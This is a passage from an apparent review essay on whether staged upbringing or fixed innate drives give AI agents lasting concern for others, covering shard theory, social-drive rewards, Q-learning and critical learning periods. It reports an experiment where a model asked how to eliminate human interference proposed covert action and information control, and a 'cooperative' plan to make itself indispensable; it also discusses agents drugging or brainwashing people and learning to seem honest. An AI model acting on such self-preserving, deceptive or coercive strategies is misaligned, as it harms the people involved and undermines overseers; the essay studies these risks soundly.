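- Facts would come as lived experience, with a kind grandfather explaining forestry and also the duty to look after forests.
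- The "I" would take part in conversations as a student, friend or relative.
- The material would progress from simple to complex, for example from definitions of honesty to historical cases of corruption and then to dilemmas in medicine and law.
- The text would reflect the chosen values from the very first word.

Only the progression from simple to complex is strictly staging. Introducing values at the start changes the timing, and the rest of the proposal changes the content. The proposal also lacks caregiver scaffolding, because the grandfather is part of a script and cannot notice when his pupil is confused. Existing language models would rewrite the text, in the hope that the model trained on it would absorb their values more deeply than they did. The paper reports no experiment. It warns against relying too much on comparisons with children, but adds that humans are the only known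 example of aligning an organism with general intelligence.

Mossakowski and Grass (2026) give the caregiver a central role in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*. In their "autonomy-supporting parenting", the caregiver starts with strong guidance and gradually hands over decisions, beginning in limited areas. The caregiver relies on dialogue and negotiation rather than control, and wants the AI to develop values of its own. This is almost the opposite of value closure, since such parents accept that they cannot precisely predict how the child will turn out.

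Mossakowski and Grass offer one case as a proof of concept. Cade, a system of several agents built on Anthropic's model Claude, emailed them after they had posted an early version of their paper. Over about three months, Cade's operator went from approving all its external actions to mostly observing. Cade also logged seven occasions when Claude's trained compliance conflicted with positions Cade had stated. On six of them, Cade complied without noticing the conflict at the time. Most of this evidence comes from Cade's own reports, although the operator confirmed the design, and there was no second system for comparison. Claude had also finished its training before any of this began, so Cade did not have a childhood in Asada's or Minai's sense.

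In Drechsler and Plump's Formal Raising, some of the moral lessons are rules that a computer can check. Each rule has a priority, and some are absolute. A program compares two actions from the highest priority down, and at the first level where they differ, it picks the one that breaks fewer rules. Suppose an attacker asks where someone is. A true answer endangers a life (priority 100), while a lie breaks the rule on truthfulness (priority 50), so the program picks the lie without anyone having to write an exception for attackers. If two actions tie at every level, the program reports the tie, and a teacher can turn it into a new lesson.

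Drechsler and Plump wrote the part that chooses between actions as a small demonstration program but did not raise a model with it. The program also depends on someone or something else to label the actions correctly. It ranks avoiding serious harm (priority 90) above respecting autonomy (priority 70), so it would keep the scissors from the girl, but only if another part of the system had already recognised that scissors could seriously hurt her. Designers set these priorities by hand, as they do the weight w, so the method has more in common with a fixed empathy reward than its name suggests.

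### Four claims that could be tested

These proposals tend to bundle at least four claims about upbringing, any of which could be true without the others.

Supporters say that values learned early are harder to remove. *From Model Training to Model Raising* makes this prediction, and Minai wants values so deeply embedded that violating them becomes "mentally intolerable" for the agent. Both rely on analogies with children. The experiments that supporters cite show only that values added late can be very easy to remove. Mossakowski and Grass, for example, mention work by Zhan and colleagues, who undid a model's safety training with 340 examples. Early values might be just as easy to remove. A proper test would be to teach two models the same values, one at the start of training and the other at the end, and compare how much retraining it takes to undo them. Researchers have run similar tests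 by varying when a language model first sees safety data.

Another claim is that concepts learned in stages generalise further. Lim and Okuno's robot offers some experimental support, since it generalised from baby talk to adult speech. But to show that the staging was responsible, one would need to compare it with a second robot that heard the same voices in a random order.

In an experiment in *Developmental Support Approach to AI's Autonomous Growth*, Endo (2025) had language models answer moral dilemmas, grade their own answers on Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, and rewrite them as if from a higher stage. After training on the rewritten answers, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave answers at the highest stage. Endo then gave the original and trained models a prompt unlike the training dilemmas. It told them to protect themselves at any cost and asked how to eliminate human interference.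 The original model suggested controlling information and acting covertly, while the trained one proposed cooperation.

This is weaker support for staged training than it looks, because Endo trained the model directly on the improved answers instead of taking it through the stages, and did not compare different orders. If anything, the result suggests that a model can skip the early stages and still learn to write like a moral sage. The cooperative answer also included a plan to make people see the model's existence as "natural and indispensable", which is still a strategy for self-preservation.

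Supporters also hold that a caregiver supplies information that a reward cannot. Asada describes a small-scale example, a robot built by Watanabe and colleagues. When the robot made an emotional expression, a caregiver mimicked or exaggerated it, and the robot linked the caregiver's face with its own internal state at that moment. Later it could infer the caregiver's state from the face alone. A single reward number would not have taught it which face goes with which state.

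The kitchen example shows a more practical advantage. A robot that learns about scissors only by trial and error from its reward finds out that handing them back is dangerous when a child gets cut. A father can teach the same lesson without an injury by taking the scissors away and shaking his head. This is a good reason to have a caregiver, but not to give up a fixed reward, because the father's gestures are evidence about the girl's welfare and an agent with a constant reward could also learn from them. Caregivers also pass on their faults, as the scolded robot showed.

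The most important claim for powerful AI is that values learned alongside abilities continue to constrain an agent as those abilities increase. Minai argues that this happens in people, who learn values at a level that fits their current abilities. A child who learns to avoid tantrums is likely to become a more responsible adult, and owners house-train a dog before its choices become too complex. Both are analogies, and the dog offers little reassurance about powerful AI because it never becomes cleverer than its owner. Minai accepts that even deep values may fail under stress or bad influences, as they do in people.

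This claim also depends on how well early concepts generalise. A young robot might learn not to hurt people in a world where hurting means bumping into them. If it later learns to manage medicines, that rule won't protect anyone unless its concept of harm has broadened too. Mossakowski and Grass predict that AI systems raised this way will be more stable, less prone to deception and reward hacking, and better at decisions that neither their training nor their written rules cover. Researchers could check these predictions, for example by teaching an agent values at a modest level of ability, continuing to train it only on new skills, and testing whether it still treats others as well.

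Bieger, Thórisson and Wang make a related but independent argument in *Safe Baby AGI* that a new general AI will start with little knowledge and few resources, so its makers can study and correct it while it is still fairly harmless. Mossakowski and Grass similarly argue that early failures are easier to recover from. This seems sensible, but it supports increasing an agent's powers slowly, and it applies just as well to an agent with a fixed empathy reward.

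### Envy lies on the same path

The first objection to staged development comes from Asada's own model, in which development continues past sympathy to envy and schadenfreude (pleasure at someone else's misfortune). Both draw on the same abilities as sympathy. The agent has to perceive another's emotion, recognise that it belongs to someone else, and respond with a different emotion of its own. In schadenfreude, that response is the opposite of what the other person feels.

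Asada thinks this depends on group membership. People in the same group synchronise their emotions, and if two groups compete, hostility towards the other side may emerge. In the general formula, this hostility corresponds to a negative w for outsiders. An agent that completes every stage is therefore capable of enjoying another's pain.

A defender of the staged approach can say that an agent with these abilities won't necessarily misuse them. A nurse and a torturer both need to know what hurts. A robot that understands envy might also work out why an older brother has hidden his sister's birthday present. That is fair, but it means the abilities alone don't explain why an agent would turn out kind.

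The defender could also propose stopping the agent's development at sympathy and fixing its values there. Asada's model makes that difficult because, if later abilities emerge from earlier ones, envy is not a separate module that a designer can leave out. Keeping the robot away from rival groups would also be difficult, at least in a home with two children, who may take opposing sides.

A better reply is to combine the two approaches by giving everyone's welfare a constant positive weight in the agent's reward throughout its stages. Another's apparent misfortune would then always lower the agent's reward, whatever abilities it had developed. But the reward would then be responsible for favouring sympathy over schadenfreude, while the stages would only supply the skills.

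Byrnes made a similar point in an exchange with Viteri, in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*. Viteri argues that training matters more than built-in machinery for a sufficiently capable AI, and that alignment researchers should think of themselves as parents. The argument rests partly on the idea that competence favours cooperation. Octopuses that invented modern AI would first have needed to cooperate on a huge scale, so Viteri expects they would have reasonably human values. But Viteri also expects AI to become smart before it becomes wise, so good parenting would have to come first.

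Byrnes replied that a chess program in a loving family's house would, like the robot vacuum cleaner, learn only its own task. Children play with each other because they want to, and Byrnes attributes that to a drive in their brains rather than to their parents. Viteri answered that programmers need to build something in, but that they can do it lightly, by shaping how the AI interacts with its environment rather than by hard-coding right and wrong. Neither thinks an upbringing can work on just any machine, but they disagree about how much has to be there before it starts. The stages explain less if more has to be built in first.

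## The case for simple drives and ordinary learning

Supporters of the compact-generator hypothesis think an agent needs little built in beyond a general learner and a few innate drives, such as a liking for sugar or smiling faces. They think these drives train the learner, which then picks up values such as friendship and honesty from experience.

The hypothesis draws mainly on the work of four AI safety researchers: Alex Turner, Quintin Pope, Steven Byrnes and Beren Millidge. All four think most of the human brain learns from scratch, but they disagree about how much the drives contribute to what people end up wanting. They argue mostly from neuroscience and everyday life rather than from experiments on artificial agents.

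### What genes can and cannot specify

Turner starts from a problem in AI design, using the example of an AI meant to value trees. The trained network will probably contain a concept of a tree, but nobody knows before training which parts of the network will encode it. So nobody can write code in advance that will look inside the network and count the trees it represents.

The same obstacle applies to human genes. They are in place before a child learns anything, and the local wiring of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, probably starts out mostly random. The concept of death will therefore form at an unpredictable place in each brain. Turner infers that genes cannot specify a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death, their family, or someone of higher status. Genes can specify circuits that respond to the senses, because the nerve cells of the eye are in a predictable place.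 For example, they could specify a crude detector for cute faces and connect it to reward.

If that is right, the innate part of human values must be fairly simple. In the discussion of *The big picture of alignment talk part 1*, a reader makes a related argument that the genome's small size leaves room for tens or hundreds of innate items, each about as complex as a fuzzy face detector.

Turner doubts that concepts settle in roughly the same place in everyone, where a circuit could find them, because the brains of people born blind develop very different functional areas. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in these people, who still care about others. Turner once put the chance that genes get round this obstacle for several interesting kinds of thought at 3%, but he raised it to 30% in 2024, after the discovery of a training method that roughly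 controls where in a network certain things are learned. His argument is therefore a reason to expect simple drives, but far from a proof.

### How a liking for sugar becomes a love of juice

Pope and Turner build on this argument in shard theory. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Pope, describes it as focusing on what AI training and human learning have in common. Shard theory assumes that most of the cortex starts out randomly wired, that the brain constantly learns to predict what it will sense next, and that reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it.

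Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who happens to grab a pouch of apple juice and drink from it. An innate circuit detects sugar and sends a reward, which strengthens a reflex to reach for any pouch in view. Later, once she has a rough model of the room, she turns round, finds the pouch behind her and drinks. The reward strengthens turning round when she believes there is juice behind her. After many such episodes, she can make plans to get juice and has come to value it, even though the innate circuit detects only sugar. Pope and Turner call the resulting bundle of habits and plans a shard. It is most active in situations like those in which it formed.

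Concern for others could grow in the same way. Suppose an innate circuit rewards the sight of a smile. Comforting a child often leads to a smile, and safe children smile more, so the reward strengthens both comforting children and keeping them safe. The resulting concern would be strongest face to face, because that is where the rewards came. This would explain why most people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them but would not give the price of the shoes to save one far away. It would also fit the experiment in which people offered no more to save eight anonymous children than to save one. A household robot that acquired its concern this way might be devoted to the child it lives with but barely interested in a neighbor's child.

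Shard theory does rule out some claims about how people behave. Pope and Turner give the made-up example that people become timid near tall sunflowers. Nothing in most people's past would have rewarded timidity around sunflowers, so the theory predicts no such effect.

It also has gaps. Pope and Turner admit that they don't really understand how simple circuitry produces the embarrassment people feel after sending a drunken text, and they could only guess when a reader asked about romantic jealousy. Both are social emotions, so these gaps are a worry for anyone counting on simple drives to produce empathy.

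### Why a short list of drives can produce complicated values

The hypothesis can be written as

values = f(drives, learner, environment)

where the learner is the general learning algorithm and the environment is everything the agent meets, including its own body and culture.

The reader who raised the genome argument also asked whether it contradicts the view, common in AI safety, that human values are too complex for any short description. It doesn't, because the drives are only one of three inputs. Ignoring a small constant, the length of the shortest full description obeys

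length(values) ≤ length(drives) + length(learner) + length(environment)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 bits describe all the drives, and that a child's culture determines the answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to wear shoes indoors or eat pork. Someone with the drives and a perfect copy of the learner might still need another 10,000 bits to work out what the adult values. Similarly, a language model's basic training objective, to predict the next word, fits on one line, but what the model learns from it depends on a vast collection of text.

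*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* makes the bolder claim that aligning an AI with human values is possible only because evolution routed motivation through a few narrow channels. Even if it did, values that pass through a narrow channel need not be simple. For example, a language model might represent elephants along a single direction in its internal space, so that one number measures how elephant-like its current thought is. Sending that number to an alien wouldn't explain elephants, because it means something only to a system that has already learned about them.

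The same goes for an empathy reward. Its formula fits on one line partly because it represents the estimate of another's welfare as a single number and leaves out the knowledge needed to produce it. A good estimate may require most of what the agent knows about people.

### Drives or culture

Byrnes gives the drives a larger role than Millidge does. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* summarises how he divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem starts out much like an untrained neural network and learns from experience. The steering subsystem, which Byrnes places in the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals, priorities and reward signals that shape the learning.

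In his terms, the steering subsystem holds the innate drives, and a desire is a learned concept that was active just before a reward and so came to seem good in itself. *Social drives 1* gives two of his own desires as examples, world peace and a nap. How a hardwired circuit becomes attached to the right learned concept is a separate and difficult problem.

Millidge thinks that human values are mainly concepts people learn from language and culture, and are only loosely connected to innate drives. Hunger and cold dominate people's decisions while they last. Once people are fed and warm, they receive few strong innate rewards, so they fall back on asking what they should do, and they answer with what they have learned from their culture. Words like "right" and "good" already have pleasant associations, which spread to whatever people hear mentioned alongside them. Millidge uses this to explain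 why people who agree on one political issue often come to agree on other, logically unrelated ones.

Byrnes replied that people absorb culture because their drives make them want to, and that they choose whom to copy. Thirteen-year-olds, for example, copy seventeen-year-olds, whom they admire, and ignore forty-year-olds. An agent with different drives could grow up in a human family, learn all its customs and not want to follow any of them. Byrnes accepts that today's language models, unlike people, absorb culture directly by learning to predict human text. Millidge's account may therefore describe them better than it describes children.

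### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes has also suggested which drives make people kind. He proposes that a single brain circuit produces four kinds of reward, depending on whether a person sees someone else as a friend or an enemy, and whether that other person is thinking about them.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: I enjoy their pleasure and dislike their suffering | Approval Reward: I enjoy their good opinion of me |
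| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I enjoy their suffering | Provocation Reward: I enjoy upsetting them |

The circuit is hypothetical, and nobody has yet identified the neurons that would make it up.

Byrnes would leave the drives in the bottom row out of a machine. An agent with all the abilities in Asada's model would then be capable of schadenfreude but have no drive that rewards it. Byrnes expects removing these drives to have side effects, but thinks designers might find ways around the side effects.

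Sympathy Reward is close to a fixed empathy reward, but it also responds to thoughts, so bad news about a friend hurts even when the friend is far away. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues that a powerful agent with only this drive would be dangerous, because Sympathy Reward depends on how people feel and not on what they want. An ordinary person has few ways to make others feel good without their cooperation, but a superintelligent agent would have many, such as "strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips" or replacing humanity with matter engineered to feel as much pleasure as possible. It would treat people's objections only as obstacles. On a smaller scale, the household robot could put a sedative in the girl's milk.

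People feel some of this pull too. *Social drives 1* gives the examples of slipping a happiness drug into an unhappy person's drink, putting people into machines that simulate a pleasant life, and, historically, lobotomies. But most people don't want to do such things, which Byrnes attributes to Approval Reward. People enjoy imagining that those they admire think well of them, even when nobody is watching. Over time, they start to take pride in respecting others' wishes and following shared norms.

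A designer might prefer to reward the agent for giving people what they want. Byrnes says he doesn't know how to give a brain-like AI a complicated goal, such as doing what people would want if they knew more, and feelings seem to him an easier target.

His argument applies most clearly to rewards that keep rising with pleasure. Yoshida and Man's grid-world agents, by contrast, lose reward when they overfeed a partner. A similar reward for mood could peak at contentment, which would remove the incentive to maximise bliss, but the agent might still force contentment on somebody who would rather grieve.

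Approval Reward also has problems. A very powerful agent could win approval by brainwashing people. And if people are honest only because they might get caught, an agent too clever to get caught has no reason to be honest. Byrnes argues both sides in an imaginary dialogue, drawing on his own experience. He worries about being caught in a lie even by someone who wouldn't mind, but it hardly bothers him to annoy people by disagreeing when he is confident he is right. He concludes that pride in honesty can differ from a wish to be liked, and that it can survive large differences in power, but only under certain conditions.

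Byrnes thinks that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because people react immediately to how someone comes across. A caregiver who praises a robot for honest answers may therefore first teach it to look honest.

The two drives also have to be balanced. Sympathy Reward overwhelms everything else if it is too strong and does nothing if it is too weak. Byrnes expects a useful range in between but doesn't know where it is. Designers who set the weight w by hand have much the same difficulty.

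### Whether empathy comes free

The list of drives could be even shorter if a selfish agent developed empathy anyway. Millidge (2023) argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* that empathy develops this way by default in mammals and birds, and that it could in AI.

An agent can't try every situation, so its brain learns to predict how rewarding a new one will be from its resemblance to familiar ones. The brain also reuses concepts, because separate concepts for one's own pain and other people's would take at least twice the storage and twice the experience. "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" therefore have similar representations in the brain. A predictor that has learned to rate the first as bad will tend to rate the second as bad too, even if the other person's pain has never harmed the agent.

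Millidge's theory predicts more empathy for beings that resemble oneself, which fits the finding that people feel more empathy for species more closely related to humans. He also cites experiments in which rats refused to pull a lever for food if it shocked another rat, and a brain-imaging study in which Israeli and Palestinian adolescents showed an initial burst of empathy for both sides, then suppressed it for the other side. But an innate sympathy drive could explain all these findings equally well.

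*Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) reports that simple neural networks playing the cooperative game "Frog and Toad" can develop shared representations of self and other. This happens when the networks are a suitable size and the set-up links the two players' situations. The finding supports the part of Millidge's argument about reusing concepts, but an agent can use one concept of pain for everybody and still care only about its own pain.

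In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes compares this to tofu and feta. A child who loves tofu may feel hopeful about her first piece of feta because the two look alike, but after one bite she has a separate opinion of feta. Similarly, a person may feel vaguely good about a friend eating tofu, but when the friend eats it, the person tastes nothing and stays hungry. The predicted reward never arrives, so the brain learns to distinguish a friend eating tofu from eating it oneself.

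A standard learning rule shows how this works. After each experience, the agent moves its estimate V part of the way towards the reward r it received:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Suppose, for illustration, that a child rates her own pain at −1 and, through spillover, somebody else's at −0.5. If seeing others in pain brings her no reward or punishment, r is 0. With α = 0.1, her estimate for the other person's pain shrinks by a tenth each time and reaches about −0.06 after twenty occasions. If a sympathy drive makes r −0.5 each time, the estimate stays at −0.5.

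Byrnes agrees with Millidge that people will go on using one concept of pain for themselves and others. He thinks this overlap gives them something like cognitive empathy, because it helps them understand what others feel. He denies only that it makes them care, which would be affective empathy.

In reply to this objection, Millidge accepted that people lose a lot of empathy with age and experience. He suggested that where empathy lasts, the brain has a mechanism that turns the spillover into real reward. This is close to Byrnes's view, since such a mechanism would act as a sympathy drive. Spillover might produce the initial concern, and the drive might sustain it.

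Simulations give Byrnes some support. Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents could see that a partner was hungry and still did not learn to help. This was a weak test of Millidge's idea, though, because the agents received their own and their partner's energy levels as separate inputs and were unlikely to confuse them.

Alternatively, circumstances might sustain empathy without a special drive. A small child does better when her parents are healthy and happy, so she has selfish reasons to want them to be. Byrnes doubts that such concern would last. Driving was illegal, dangerous and taboo for him as a child, but he began driving without a second thought once he was old enough. He also dropped his childhood bedtime, hobbies and religious practices when his situation changed. He sees no reason why concern for his parents would have been different if only self-interest had supported it.

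This is a serious problem for staged development. Suppose the household robot learned in its first weeks to turn towards a cry because the father praised it for this. If only housework is rewarded later, turning towards a cry takes time and earns nothing, so further learning should gradually remove the habit. Keeping a term for the girl's welfare in the reward would preserve the habit, but then a robot that had skipped the early stage would probably learn it too.

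An early lesson could outlast its reward if designers stopped the relevant learning, or if the robot never again met a situation that would correct the lesson. It could also matter if the robot did something irreversible before the lesson was corrected. Byrnes takes this last possibility seriously because an advanced AI may act quickly or modify itself while it still has its early desires.

### What the hypothesis predicts about upbringing

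On the strictest reading, an agent's drives and learning algorithm determine its values and the environment hardly matters, so any ordinary upbringing would do. Staging might help an agent learn sooner, but two agents with the same drives would end up with the same values, even if one had its lessons in a carefully planned order and the other in a random order.

Pope and Turner accept something like this for basic concern for others. They point out that human development produces people who care about one another, at least some of the time, despite large differences in genes, culture and experience. But they also conjecture that people come to value real things like juice partly because of the order in which the brain learns. A baby has reflexes first, then a model of the room, and then the ability to plan. This sequence comes from how the brain learns, without anyone designing it. An AI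 that had a detailed model of the world before its first reward might turn out differently, so the order of learning could matter even under shard theory.

Byrnes also starts near the strict reading. His first approximation is that the makers of an advanced AI should mostly forget about its childhood, because it would keep learning in the real world. He qualifies this because people from very different cultures have different ideas of a good life, and extreme neglect in childhood does lasting harm. He thinks raising an AI in a loving family would probably work if the AI had the right drives, but would not work without them, just as raising wolves or chimpanzees at home sometimes fails.

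He doubts that a family is necessary or practical, though. An AI that ran a thousand times faster than a brain could go through about twenty years of experience in a week, but its human parents could not talk any faster. He would rather have it learn mostly by watching people on video, which developers can speed up. This is a practical objection specifically to caregiver scaffolding, and designers could still show the videos in a careful order.

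If the environment helps generate values, the same drives should produce different values in another body or culture, or at another speed. Byrnes and Millidge both accept this. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* warns that human social instincts have always developed in a human body and culture, and at human speed, so copying them into an AI may not reproduce human behaviour. Millidge expects the training curriculum and the AI's embodiment to matter a great deal. An AI spread across a data centre may represent human pain quite differently from any state of its own, which would leave less of the overlap that empathy relies on.

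Rats provide some experimental evidence. Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014), in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, tested whether rats would free a trapped stranger. Rats raised from birth with another strain helped strangers of that strain but not of their own. Whatever drive makes rats help, experience had determined which rats they helped. The result shows that the content of an upbringing matters, but not that its order does. A designer could take it as a reason to introduce a robot to many kinds of people and animals, in any order.

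Drives may also change with age. Byrnes describes them as circuits that respond to hormones, among other signals, and hormone levels change as people grow up. He also includes teenage angst among the human social instincts that he would rather leave out of an AI. If a child's drives change in strength, her reward at age t is something like

R(t) = w₁(t) × d₁ + w₂(t) × d₂ + …

where each d is the signal from one drive and each w(t) is its weight at that age. Such a reward isn't fixed, because its terms change during training, but no caregiver decides when they change either. Children would then be a poor example for both sides, since they grow up with a built-in reward that follows its own timetable. A designer who copied only adult drives into a new machine would be leaving that timetable out, and nobody knows how much of human kindness depends on it.

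## Does the order of experience leave lasting marks?

Reinforcement learning theory gives a good reason to expect that an agent's upbringing will leave no trace. The argument is simplest for Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps a table with one number for each action in each situation. This number, the Q-value, estimates the total discounted reward the agent will get if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The agent corrects each entry with the same kind of rule as the child's rating of other people's pain, extended to count later rewards:

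Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the situation, a the action, r the reward, s′ the next situation and a′ any action available there. The step size α sets how much the entry changes.

Mathematicians have proved that the table reaches the correct values for the current reward, whatever numbers it started with, if two conditions hold. The agent must try every action in every situation infinitely many times. The step sizes must also shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so that an entry can change by any amount, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, so that it eventually settles.

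Under these conditions, an agent's early stages can change only the numbers in the table when the final stage begins, and the influence of those numbers fades with further updates. Even with a constant α of 0.1, only about 0.5% of an entry's starting value is left after 50 updates. The computer scientist Mark Humphrys points out that poor early samples have no effect in the long run if later ones are accurate. A robot with two years of careful upbringing and a new one should therefore end up treating a crying girl the same way, as long as they have the same final reward.

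### Bonuses that leave the goal alone

A designer who raises a robot in stages may also want to reward intermediate steps, such as turning towards a cry. These extra rewards, called shaping rewards, can backfire. In his slides, Klassen (2016) quotes two researchers who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards its goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

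Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever it moves from s to s′. Every policy that was best without the bonus is still best with it, and the bonus creates no new best policies. The reason is that the bonus lowers the correct Q-value of every action in situation s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other bonus of this general kind can change the best policy in some worlds.

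In Klassen's version of the bicycle problem, each move gives a reward of −1, each move towards the goal adds a bonus of 3, and there is no discounting. Going forward and back again therefore yields 3 − 2 = 1, and the cyclist can repeat this forever. With potentials that rise by 3 at each step towards the goal, going back also subtracts 3, so the same loop yields −2.

The theorem also shows why the missing discount factor matters in Yoshida and Man's empathy reward. They reward a fall in drive with D − D′, whereas a shaping reward with Φ = −D would be D − γD′. Their version therefore includes an extra penalty of (1 − γ)D′, which at their discount factor of 0.99 is 1% of the drive at every step. In a task that never ends, this penalty is the agent's only incentive to keep itself and its partner fed. If the reward were changed to D − γD′, every policy would be equally good.

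Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learner given a potential-based bonus learns exactly like one without the bonus whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s), the potential of each state s. An early training stage that uses these bonuses is therefore equivalent to a choice of starting values, whose effect disappears with unlimited experience. Starting values can still matter a great deal before then. Wiewiora notes that an agent whose values start too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find its goal.

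According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses that are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

### Two actions and five lessons

Real agents violate the assumptions of the convergence proof in at least four ways. They try only some of the available actions, their choices determine what data they get, they use the same network weights for many situations, and they may become less able to learn. The first two are enough to make the effects of early experience last, even for an agent that stores what it learns in a simple table.

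Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot hears a child cry and can either help or carry on cleaning. The reward is 2 for helping and 1 for cleaning, and its choice doesn't affect later encounters. The robot starts with an estimate of 0 for helping and 0.5 for cleaning, always picks the action with the higher estimate, and updates that estimate with a learning rate of α = 0.1. It therefore always cleans, and its estimate for cleaning rises towards 1. Because it never helps, its estimate for helping stays at 0, even though the reward for helping is twice as large.

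A caregiver guides a second, identical robot through five episodes of helping, then leaves it alone. The five episodes raise its estimate for helping to 2 × (1 − 0.9⁵), or about 0.82. Because this is above 0.5, the robot keeps helping, and its estimate climbs towards 2. A third robot gets the same five lessons, but only after a hundred encounters in which it cleaned.

| Robot | Estimate for helping when left alone | Estimate for cleaning when left alone | What it does from then on |
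|---|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 0 | 0.50 | Cleans |
| Five lessons at the start | 0.82 | 0.50 | Helps |
| Five lessons after 100 encounters | 0.82 | 1.00 | Cleans |

All three robots have the same reward throughout. Three lessons would have been enough at the start, but after a hundred encounters it would have taken seven, because the lessons would have had more earlier experience to outweigh.

The lasting difference arises because the robots choose their own experience. If designers had made the second robot clean during a hundred encounters after its lessons, its table would have matched the third robot's exactly, and it would have gone back to cleaning too.

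A little exploration also removes the difference. If the untaught robot picked an action at random 5% of the time, it would help in about one encounter in forty. It would need to help seven times before it preferred helping, which would take roughly 280 encounters, or less than a year with a child who cries once a day. But few parents would want a robot that sometimes acts at random near a toddler, so household robots may explore very little.

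The early lessons last only because the final reward also favors helping. If helping earned nothing, the second robot's estimate would fall below 0.5 after five more encounters, and the robot would start cleaning. Byrnes's objection that unrewarded habits fade therefore still stands. The caregiver helped the robot find a good action that it would otherwise have kept missing.

### Damage that outlasts its cause

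A neural network doesn't store each situation in a separate table entry, so a lesson about one situation can alter the agent's response to others. The best-known evidence that early training leaves lasting marks on such networks comes from image classifiers. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained networks to sort small photographs into ten classes. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each image from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. They switched to the sharp images after a different number of epochs (passes through the training images) for each network, then trained for 160 more epochs, so every network had the same amount of training on sharp images.

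If the training images stayed blurred beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and it made up to three times as many errors as one that had seen only sharp images. In another test, the blur lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most harm around epoch 30, when the network would normally be improving quickly, and little or none late in training.

Networks first trained on upside-down images or swapped class labels soon caught up, with no lasting damage. Replacing the images with random noise did less damage than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that this is because a network trained on blurred images learns, wrongly, that photographs contain no fine detail, while one trained on noise learns nothing about photographs.

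They also measured the Fisher information in the weights, which indicates how much the network's answers depend on them. If the weights change by a small amount δw, the network's output probabilities change by about

δw · F δw

where F is the Fisher information matrix. The sum of the matrix's diagonal rose steeply early in training and then fell, even though accuracy was still improving. The network was most vulnerable to blur while this number was high. A long period of blur also shifted the information from the middle layers to the top ones, and sharp images could not shift it back once the critical period was over.

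Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found similar effects in networks that only multiply their input by one matrix after another. The task was to fill in the missing entries of a 100 × 100 table with a simple underlying pattern. Networks that had first trained for a long time on a more complicated pattern did worse, but only if they had more than one layer. Starting with a simpler pattern did no harm.

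In the equations for these networks, depth matters because it makes stronger patterns grow faster. For a given error signal, a learned pattern's strength σ grows at a rate proportional to σ^(2 − 2/D), where D is the number of layers. With one layer, a pattern's strength doesn't affect its growth rate, but with three, a pattern ten times as strong as another grows about 21 times as fast, so early leads tend to increase.

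Early training left a lasting mark when the networks had 2,000 of the table's 10,000 entries to learn from, but not when they had 3,000 or 4,000. With few entries, many different solutions fit the data, and the network's history helps determine which one it finds. Early training might similarly affect how a household robot responds to rare events, such as a child picking up scissors, even if the robot has plenty of experience with ordinary crying.

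More recent work casts doubt on how permanent the damage is. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the result of the main blur experiment, then tested a change to the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. The rate falls by 3% every epoch in this experiment, so after 100 epochs of blur it is below 5% of its original value when the sharp images arrive. Resetting it to the original value nearly eliminated the damage. Achille and colleagues had also found a critical period with a constant learning rate, but that rate was low, and Pawlak suggests that a low constant rate can trap a network as well. Much of the damage may therefore be permanent only when the network is retrained at a low learning rate.

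Pawlak also tried starting networks on just 1,000 sharp images, 2% of the full set. This did more harm than the corrupted images had, although resetting the learning rate removed the harm completely. The result is a concern for plans to raise a robot with a single family, because narrow early experience may do more harm than blurry input. When Pawlak corrupted only some of the classes at first, the later errors were concentrated in those classes. They were harder to notice in the overall accuracy, and the higher learning rate did less to correct them.

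These experiments show that early damage can last, but not that early benefits do. In the blur experiment, the best network had no special early stage. A bad start could ruin an agent's concern for others even if a good start does nothing to protect it.

The swapped labels are probably a closer analogy for values than the blur is, because teaching a robot that a child's relief is good resembles labeling a situation. Networks that began with the wrong labels recovered. *Lost but not erased* (2026), which looks for traces of a forgotten language in speech models, cites the blur and flipping results to argue that early learning becomes entrenched mainly in low-level representations. If that carries over to social learning, a robot's early stages might permanently affect how well it reads faces, but its responses to them could still change.

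### Benefits that outlast their cause

The strongest evidence for a lasting early benefit also comes from vision. When people see a picture with the outline of an aeroplane and the texture of elephant skin, they nearly always call it an aeroplane. Most image classifiers go by the texture. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images whose sharpness, contrast and colour improved gradually, as a person's eyesight does between birth and the age of 25.

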